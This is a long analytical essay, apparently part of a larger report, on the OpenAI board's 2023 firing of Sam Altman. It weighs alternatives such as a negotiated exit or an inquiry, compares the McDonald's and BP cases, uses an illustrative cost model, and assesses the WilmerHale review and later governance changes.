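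Toner told *The Wall Street Journal* that the pressure from Altman's supporters to bring him back included an "intimidation tactic", according to Fortune (2023), and said the directors had fired him to make OpenAI stronger. If a board gives way whenever enough people threaten to leave, a chief executive can escape supervision by becoming indispensable, and later chief executives will learn to do the same.

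The signatures were also weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Rosie Campbell, who helped OpenAI prepare for artificial general intelligence, told the jury she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Some of her colleagues must have signed out of loyalty, and others because of their shares or because everyone else was signing. Very few of the signers can have known what was in Sutskever's memo.

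Altman's leverage therefore has no place in judging what he did or how serious it was. An employee who would be easy to replace deserves no harsher treatment for the same lie. But the directors were responsible for OpenAI's mission, and they could not serve it by losing the company's researchers to Microsoft. The likely departures were a real drawback of firing him abruptly, and the directors had to take them into account even if they resented the people who would leave.

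In practice this was a reason to prepare, since a board that expects a fight can line up a successor and put its reasons in writing before it acts. By Murati's account, the directors were instead willing to accept the damage. She texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. She was describing other people's views in the middle of a crisis, so the directors may have put it less starkly, though Toner had said something similar to the executives.

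At the same 2026 event, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). OpenAI's board was supposed to be one of those checks, and she was the first to sign the petition that defeated it. She might answer that a board cannot act as a check if it cannot keep the company together.

### What a negotiated exit could have offered him

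In a negotiated exit, the directors tell the chief executive privately that he has to leave and bargain with him over the terms. He gets money and some protection for his reputation in return for a calmer departure. Money would have been a weak incentive for Altman, who was already rich and says he held no equity in OpenAI, but the board had other things to offer.

| Usual term | What it does | What it could have meant for Altman |
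|---|---|---|
| Agreed statement | Both sides give the same public account | No public accusation about his candor |
| Handover | He stays for some months as an adviser and helps his successor | Time to reassure the staff and Microsoft, and a say in who replaced him |
| Pay | Severance, and sometimes shares he has not yet earned | Very little |
| Non-disparagement | Neither side criticizes the other | Protection from the stories that later came out in court |
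| Release of claims | Neither side sues the other | An end to any legal threat over the Startup Fund and other matters |

One of Altman's messages suggests the last of these mattered to him. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, after Murati told him things looked very bad, he replied that he was "still willing to just walk away if that helps." He added that he was unsure what to do if the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. He may have been sincere, or he may have wanted Murati to tell the directors how reasonable he was being. He also asked her that night whether it was time to send them the employees' letter.

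On Friday the directors could have shown Altman the document they had signed and given him the weekend to agree on terms. The offer would have been serious because they already had the votes, but it would also have given him two days to call his allies before any announcement. The directors denied him those two days, yet they still had to contend with his allies that weekend, after their public accusation had made a compromise harder.

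California law voids almost all agreements not to compete, so even with a negotiated exit the board couldn't have stopped Altman from joining Microsoft or starting a rival company the next day. It would have had to rely on his goodwill during the handover, which would have been uncomfortable for directors who no longer believed what he told them.

An agreed statement would also have been awkward for a board whose complaint was about candor. Announcing that Altman was leaving to pursue other projects would have misled employees and the public about the reason. A promise not to criticize him could have kept the directors from warning anyone about his handling of safety reviews, even if he had gone on to run another AI laboratory. They could have insisted on exceptions for regulators and safety questions, but Altman would then have got less of what he wanted.

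### McDonald's and the danger of settling early

The McDonald's case shows the risk of agreeing on exit terms before knowing the facts. In October 2019 the directors learned that the chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, had been exchanging intimate messages and videos with an employee, which company policy forbade. Outside lawyers searched his phone and questioned him, and he said there had been no other such relationships. Within weeks the directors agreed to let him leave "without cause", and he kept share awards and other benefits worth about $40 million.

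In July 2020 an employee reported another relationship. This time the investigators searched Easterbrook's email on the company's servers and found explicit pictures of three other employees, which he had deleted from his phone. He had also approved a grant of shares worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to one of them. McDonald's sued him, saying its directors would never have agreed to those terms if he had told them the truth. In December 2021 he apologized and gave back cash and shares by then worth more than $105 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American companies' disclosures, later fined him $400,000. It also found that McDonald's had not properly told investors that the board had chosen to treat his dismissal as "without cause".

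The settlement did less damage than it might have. Easterbrook left, the restaurants kept running, and the severance terms helped McDonald's recover its money. A supporter of a negotiated exit for Altman could argue that a few million dollars in legal fees is worth paying to avoid a week like the one OpenAI had after firing him.

But McDonald's had given Easterbrook mostly money, which a court can order someone to return. OpenAI would have given Altman a good public reference and a promise of silence. If its directors had found out six months later that he had knowingly invented two safety approvals, they could have retracted the reference, but by then he might have used it to raise billions of dollars for a new company. They would also have had less reason to look, because boards seldom investigate someone who has left on good terms.

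BP avoided most of this problem by settling the terms of Looney's departure after he had resigned. Three months later, when the directors had finished investigating, they decided what he would lose. OpenAI's board could have done something similar by suspending Altman, telling him that it would discuss terms once the investigators had reported, and making any agreement void if he had lied to the investigators. Altman would have lost little by this if he was innocent, and would have had a reason to confess and settle early if he was guilty.

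### An illustration: when is an inquiry worth the risk?

The numbers in this example are invented to show how a board's certainty affects the risk it should take. They are not estimates of what happened at OpenAI.

A board suspects its chief executive of serious deception. Removing him would cost 60 if he is innocent, and keeping him would cost 100 if he is guilty. The right decision costs nothing. An inquiry costs 5 and reaches the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the directors are 70% sure that he is guilty, they can expect these costs:

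- Keeping him: 0.7 × 100 = 70
- Removing him at once: 0.3 × 60 = 18
- Holding an inquiry and following its result: 5 + 0.1 × (70 + 18) = 13.8

The inquiry is the best choice, but only by 4.2. Now suppose that he may use the time to defeat the board and stay in office whatever the investigators find. If he succeeds, the expected cost of the decision rises from 8.8 to 70, an increase of 61.2. With *q* as the chance that he succeeds, the inquiry is better than immediate removal only if:

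13.8 + 61.2*q* < 18, so *q* < 4.2/61.2, or about 7%

If the directors are only 50% sure, the expected loss is 30 from removing him at once and 13 from an undisturbed inquiry, to which his victory would add 42. The inquiry is then better as long as *q*, his chance of defeating them, is below 17/42, or about 40%. Directors who are more than about 77% sure should remove him at once even if *q* is zero, because the inquiry would do more harm than the mistakes it prevented.

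These calculations assume that an immediate removal lasts, but Altman's lasted only five days. If there is a one-in-five chance that staff or investors will force the board to take him back, removing him at once becomes less attractive, and the directors can accept a larger risk during an inquiry.

| How sure the directors are | Chance that an immediate removal is reversed | An inquiry is better if his chance of defeating the board is below |
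|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 7% |
| 70% | 20% | 24% |
| 50% | None | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |

The board's defenders have a strong case on the first row. Altman had powerful allies and one wavering director he could try to persuade, and few people who knew him would have put his chance of winning below 7%. A director who was fairly sure of the charges and expected the firing to hold could reasonably have decided to fire him at once.

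The directors did not have enough evidence for either of those beliefs. They had good reasons of their own to distrust Altman, but they did little to check the memo that helped persuade them. They also seem to have thought hard about how Altman might defeat an inquiry but very little about how he might overturn a firing. He had the same allies in either case, and firing him without an explanation gave them a grievance that a suspension might have avoided.

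## What did the later review and the terms of Altman's return show?

Altman returned on terms that included several of the milder measures the directors had not chosen. He did not get his board seat back at first, outside lawyers investigated the dispute, and new directors joined the board. This arrangement, though unplanned as a test, is the closest thing to a trial of the milder course.

### The terms

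Altman and Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, set out the terms of Altman's return in messages to the staff at the end of November 2023. The other two directors were Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only member of the previous board to keep his seat. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer. Altman told the staff that the three directors would oversee "an independent review of recent events".

The terms were harder on Altman's critics than on him. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board for good, while Altman was off it for less than four months and ran the company during the review. Because he was not suspended, the OpenAI employees who talked to the lawyers still worked for him. By contrast, Market Basket's directors put Demoulas on leave before investigators questioned his employees.

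Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* disagreed about who had chosen the new directors. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, said Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the board, Wang reported. Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Altman said the outgoing board had rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider. Both accounts could be true, because a board can formally appoint people someone else suggested. Taylor and Summers have written that the former directors, including Toner and McCauley, asked them to serve.

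In his message, Altman publicly thanked Taylor and Summers, who were about to oversee an inquiry into him, for having "put their lives on hold" to help during the crisis. A committee with no part in settling the crisis would have looked more independent, although his thanks don't prove that either man was biased, and both sides had accepted Taylor and Summers.

### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers formed a special committee of the board, interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Hallie Levin and Anjan Sahni, two senior partners in its New York office, led the review, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Over three months, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives.

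OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. WilmerHale had concluded that:

- a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to the firing;
- the board's public statement accurately described its decision and its reasons;
- the decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners;
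- the directors acted quickly, without telling key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond;
- they believed that removing him would ease management problems, and did not expect it to destabilize the company;
- they acted within their "broad discretion" in firing him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The finding about the public statement got little attention, although it helps the prior board. If WilmerHale was right, the directors fired Altman over candor, not because they wanted to merge with Anthropic or slow down research. But this confirms only what the directors believed, and they could have been wrong about Altman.

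WilmerHale's approval of the directors' public statement is also somewhat at odds with its criticism of their process. The directors said their decision followed "a deliberative review process", but the lawyers found that the directors had not made a full inquiry. The lawyers may have vouched only for what the directors said about the decision and the reasons for it, not for how they described the process.

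The finding about safety seems to conflict with McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that Altman's claim about three GPT-4 safety approvals was a factor in the firing. Both can be true if the directors distrusted Altman's reports on safety but did not think any particular product was dangerous, which WilmerHale could have classed as a problem of trust. Toner had made the same distinction when she said the firing was not about AI safety. But the review does not show that safety was irrelevant, because the safety process was one of the subjects on which the directors had stopped believing him.

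### What "broad discretion" and "did not mandate removal" leave open

The final two findings distinguish between a permitted firing and a required one. The directors could dismiss Altman without any reason, so the finding about their "broad discretion" is almost no evidence of how he behaved. The finding that his conduct did not mandate removal is slightly more informative, since it rules out anything so bad that the directors had no choice.

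| What Altman might have done | Could the board fire him? | Did it have to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | Yes | No |
| Carelessly left the directors uninformed | Yes | No |
| Deliberately misled them about minor matters | Yes | Probably not |
| Knowingly gave them false assurances about safety approvals | Yes | Arguably |

WilmerHale's conclusions are consistent with any of the first three possibilities. They could even be consistent with the fourth, because boards have kept some chief executives who told serious lies, and a lawyer might hesitate to say that any board has to fire someone.

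The review gives some support to the conclusions that the prior board did not exceed its powers and that keeping Altman would not have breached its duty. It doesn't settle whether he lied, whether firing him was wise, or whether a reprimand or suspension would have worked better. OpenAI published no finding about any milder measure.

Some journalists made the result sound more favorable to Altman than it was. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) suggests a full acquittal, though the article opens more carefully, reporting that he had been cleared of any wrongdoing that would have mandated his firing. Gerut wrote that the review had absolved the board for firing Altman while also finding that it should not have fired him. WilmerHale did not go that far. It found that his conduct did not require the board to fire him, which does not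 mean that firing him was a mistake.

### Objections to the review

The most serious objection is that OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about what the lawyers had found. Toner complained that the full results remained secret, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Gerut noted that the summary did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI said WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times but did not mention a written report.

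There are ordinary reasons for such secrecy. A company that publishes its lawyers' findings may lose the right to keep related documents out of court, and witnesses who expected privacy may suffer for what they said. Uber also kept the Covington & Burling report private, but it published the firm's recommendations. OpenAI could have made a similar compromise by saying, for instance, whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved one GPT-4 enhancement or three, which would not have exposed any witness. WilmerHale presumably had access to the approval records and so could settle the gravest accusation against Altman, but the public still doesn't know whether it tried.

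*An OA update*, a forum post written as the review was ending, predicted that the review would exonerate Altman and said it had probably been too narrow from the beginning. OpenAI's description suggests a broader inquiry. The company said WilmerHale had examined the management and governance issues that people had brought to the prior board, along with others that its lawyers identified. But OpenAI published no conclusions about any of these issues, so outsiders learned about as little as they would have from a narrower review.

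The committee also had a strong interest in the outcome. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. If the lawyers had told them that Altman must be removed, they would have had to fire him again within months of a revolt by nearly the whole staff. This doesn't show that the lawyers changed their findings, and a law firm has its own reputation to protect, but the committee controlled what the public learned.

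Some of the published findings are hard to reconcile with a whitewash. A committee that only wanted to protect Altman would have had no reason to report that the prior board had accurately described its reasons for firing him and acted within its powers. It could have focused on the rushed process instead.

Taylor said, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, D'Angelo agreed, four months after voting to remove Altman. The evidence may have reassured him, or he may have thought that Altman had deserved to be fired but that firing him again would do too much damage.

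### The exchange in *The Economist*

After leaving the board, Toner and McCauley published *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024. They argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and that governments should regulate AI (Toner and McCauley, 2024). They had joined OpenAI hoping that its structure could be a model for other companies, but had concluded that it didn't work.

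They also defended the firing, writing that the board had a duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission" (quoted in Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They accused Altman of fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to The Decoder. They cited his return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff as signs that things had since got worse. Sutskever and Jan Leike had both left OpenAI that month. Together they had led its Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep very capable AI under human control.

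Taylor and Summers replied four days later. They relied mainly on the WilmerHale review, to which they said both women had contributed "ample input", and on its finding that the firing did not arise from safety concerns. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called the point about safety an attack on a strawman, because the prior board had complained about candor and had never said it acted because of an immediate danger.

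Marcus is right that the safety finding does not address the accusation of lying. Still, Toner and McCauley had defended the firing in an article about whether companies can be trusted to develop AI responsibly, so many readers would have assumed the firing was about safety. Taylor and Summers had some reason to correct that impression. They would have been more persuasive if they had also said whether WilmerHale found that Altman had made any false statements to the board.

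They answered better on ChatGPT, writing that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That makes Altman's silence easier to excuse, but it does not contradict Toner's account.

After dealing with OpenAI almost every day for half a year, Taylor and Summers also said they considered Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as quoted by Kachwala. They had observed him as directors, so this is among the few first-hand accounts of how he treated a board after his return.

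Altman's apparent candor with the new board is weak evidence about how he had treated the previous one. Almost anyone fired for a lack of candor would take care to keep the next board informed. Directors also cannot easily notice what a chief executive has left out.

But Altman's motives matter less than his behavior to the choice between firing him and doing something milder. If he became forthcoming because he was afraid of losing his job, the directors got what they needed, whatever his character. A credible warning in the summer of 2023 might have had the same effect. A letter from four directors, though, might have made far less of an impression than the firing, which Altman called an "incredible betrayal" in court, as Wang reported.

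### The changes of March 2024

Altman regained his board seat on the day OpenAI published the summary. Brockman stayed on as president without a board seat. The board also elected three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

At the same time, OpenAI also announced new governance guidelines, a tighter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy.

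Several of these changes addressed complaints from 2023. The prior board had been too small and too divided to appoint anyone, and it had learned by accident that Altman owned the Startup Fund. Later that month, Altman transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, one of its partners. This change of paperwork fixed one of the prior board's best-supported complaints while Altman stayed in his job.

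In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the corporation's directors. It is unclear what happened to some of the 2024 changes after that.

| Change | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
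| Three new directors | A small, deadlocked board | Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman stayed through the reorganization; Simo left the board in 2025 to work for Altman |
| Governance guidelines | Few settled rules about what the board should hear | Unclear |
| Stricter conflict-of-interest policy | The Startup Fund | Still in use in October 2024; unclear since |
| Anonymous hotline | Employees' fear of approaching directors | OpenAI revised its wider policy on raising concerns by January 2026 |
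| Mission and strategy committee | Weak oversight of the mission | Unclear |

The rules on reporting concerns are the best documented. In its October 2024 policy, OpenAI (2024) promised not to retaliate against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". Staff could report violations of the conflict-of-interest policy, among other things. OpenAI (2026) published a revised policy in January, which again covered concerns about AI safety. A rule like this would have helped the employees who were wary of talking to directors in 2023. Its value depends on whether staff believe it, and three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak up.

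OpenAI formed a board-led safety and security committee at the end of May 2024, as Kachwala reported. The committee may matter more than anything on the March list. Altman was a member until September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can stop a model's release. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's.

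This is close to the control that the independent directors most lacked, because Kolter's committee can ask for safety records itself instead of relying on Altman's reports. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, told the jury that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Local News Matters. Kolter's arrival on the board in August 2024 partly addresses that concern, because he does research on AI safety. Toner was still worried about the "fragility" of the Deployment Safety Board when she gave her deposition, Local News Matters reported.

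The directors now have better ways to find out whether Altman is misleading them, but other changes have made him harder to remove. Since the reorganization, firing him has required a two-thirds vote instead of a simple majority. Taylor chaired both the nonprofit's and the company's boards when he testified in May 2026, which limits how independently the nonprofit can judge the company. Simo, one of the three people elected to supervise Altman, began reporting to him when she became head of OpenAI's applications business.

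### Did Altman become more candid?

On the day he rejoined the board, Altman apologized for how he had handled a dispute with a former director, evidently Toner, who he thought was harming OpenAI. He wrote that he should have handled it with "more grace and care". He was admitting to bad manners rather than dishonesty, and the apology does not settle what he had told other directors about McCauley's opinion of Toner.

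In May 2024, a dispute over OpenAI's treatment of departing employees raised the question of Altman's honesty again. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that the company had asked people who left to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth.

Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He admitted that the company's exit documents had contained a clause allowing it to do so, and called this one of the few times he had been truly embarrassed while running OpenAI. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote. Fortune (2024) recalled the remark when it covered Toner's interview.

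Piper then published further documents showing that in April 2023 Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held employees' equity. Those papers gave the company wide powers to take the equity back. His signature makes his explanation harder to accept but doesn't disprove it, because chief executives sign many long contracts drafted by their lawyers and few read every clause. He also responded well. He took the blame publicly, and within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the promise or cancel their equity.

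The contract dates from before the firing, so only Altman's explanation is evidence about his behavior afterward. If he knew about the clause, he misled his staff and the public six months after his return. If he didn't, he had failed to keep track of something important, as his defenders say he did with the safety reviews. Either way, he gave the explanation to employees and the public, so it does not show that he kept anything from the new directors, who vouched for his openness less than two weeks later.

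Campaigners have treated the episode as part of a larger pattern. Tech Oversight Project (2025), an American group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, announced a report on OpenAI drawn from more than 200 sources. The report covered the threats to equity, broken safety commitments, and possible conflicts of interest among the directors overseeing the restructuring. Its backers wanted stricter oversight, and much of their material concerns OpenAI as a company rather than Altman's dealings with his board.

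The same is true of Campbell's testimony about safety staff. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team, and she left because she saw no other job there that would let her continue the work. She said it would be "difficult to achieve the mission without that kind of work". If she is right, the new directors have allowed OpenAI to drift from its purpose, but a chief executive can change a company's priorities openly.

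Murati worked for Altman until September 2024, so she could have been the best witness on whether he had changed. But her testimony that he was "not always" candid with her was about the period up to fall 2023. It supports the original complaint and can't show whether his behavior improved afterward.

Altman's outside investments still draw suspicion. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed him about possible conflicts of interest involving the social media company Reddit and Helion, SiliconANGLE reported. Altman owned about a third of Helion. A congressional committee was looking into other companies he had invested in. But an investment the directors know about is a different problem from one they discover by accident, and Altman says he stays out of deals that pose such conflicts.

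Taylor gave the most favorable verdict, testifying in May 2026 that Altman "has done a great job as CEO", according to the news site The Slop. He had chaired OpenAI's board for two and a half years by then, so he knew far more about Altman's recent work than Toner or McCauley did, but he was also defending his own decision to keep Altman. A chief executive can do a great job of building a company, as Altman plainly had, while telling his directors less than they ought to know. Taylor's 2024 statement that Altman had been "highly forthcoming" is more relevant to candor, although it covers only Taylor's first six months as chair.

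As far as the trial coverage shows, no director who has supervised Altman since November 2023 has accused him of misleading the board. This is some evidence that he has been candid with them, because those directors included D'Angelo, who had experienced the earlier problems himself. The evidence would be stronger if any of them had described how they checked what Altman told them.

### A trial without a board in charge

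Altman himself has given the main reason to doubt that these events tested the milder course. In a podcast interview that Musk's lawyers confronted him with, he said that the board was legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure", according to California Insider.

A lesser measure, such as a written warning, works partly because the employee believes dismissal may follow. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could legally have fired Altman with two votes out of three, but the previous board had just fired him and had to take him back. He accepted the review and the temporary loss of his seat while his staff and Microsoft were both behind him, and it is not obvious what the new directors could have done if he had then ignored them.

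Even if Altman kept a weak board well informed, he might not have done the same for a strong one. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive may be open with friendly directors and guarded with strict ones. Taylor and Summers had helped resolve the crisis in his favor and said publicly that they had full confidence in him, so their experience doesn't show how he would have treated Toner and McCauley if they had reprimanded him and demanded the safety records.

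It would also be unfair to blame the milder course for anything Altman has done since, because the 2023 directors would have imposed the same measures before a revolt had shown how much support he had. They could have kept him off the board until he had answered each accusation and made his job depend on the lawyers' findings, whereas he was already back in the job when Taylor and Summers hired the lawyers.

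The individual changes are more informative, because some of them do not depend on the threat of firing Altman. He could hand over the Startup Fund even if no one could fire him, and a committee with its own access to safety records can check his statements against them. The prior board could have asked for both in 2023.
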